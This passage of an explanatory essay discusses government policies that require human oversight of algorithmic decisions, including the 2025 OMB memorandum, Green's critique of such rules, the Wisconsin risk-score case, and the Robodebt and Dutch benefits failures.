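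In an April 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements. The memorandum does not cover state and local bodies, which include most of the American courts, police forces and child-protection agencies in the studies above.

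### The case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting and correcting a wrong recommendation. Because the policies assume that people can, governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial tools, and vendors and agencies can blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong. An agency can also satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

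A Wisconsin case illustrates the second flaw. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret from the defendant. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to disregard the score, and required a written warning about the score's limits. It did not ask for evidence that judges would recognise a wrong score, or that the warning would help them do so.

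Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. The article in The Parliament Magazine gives examples, including child-welfare workers who corrected erroneous advice, and argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, though it puts less weight on public approval. The findings from Allegheny County and Colorado support the claim that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. They don't justify requiring a reviewer everywhere, because the workers in both places had information that the tool lacked, and many reviewers don't have such information.

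Another objection is that institutions fail too. Robodebt continued despite legal advice and tribunal rulings against its method, and the Dutch parliament and courts also failed the parents accused of fraud. Public review before adoption might have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging of incomes, which anyone with irregular work could have recognised. It would have been less likely to catch a fault like Allegheny's false zeros, which arose while the system was running and could be seen only by someone with the family's records.

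Green's claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt bad tools is harder to test than the claim that people oversee those tools badly, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have abandoned a tool, while others might have used it with no reviewer. Experiments on officials cannot settle this, but comparing what agencies bought before and after such a rule took effect might.
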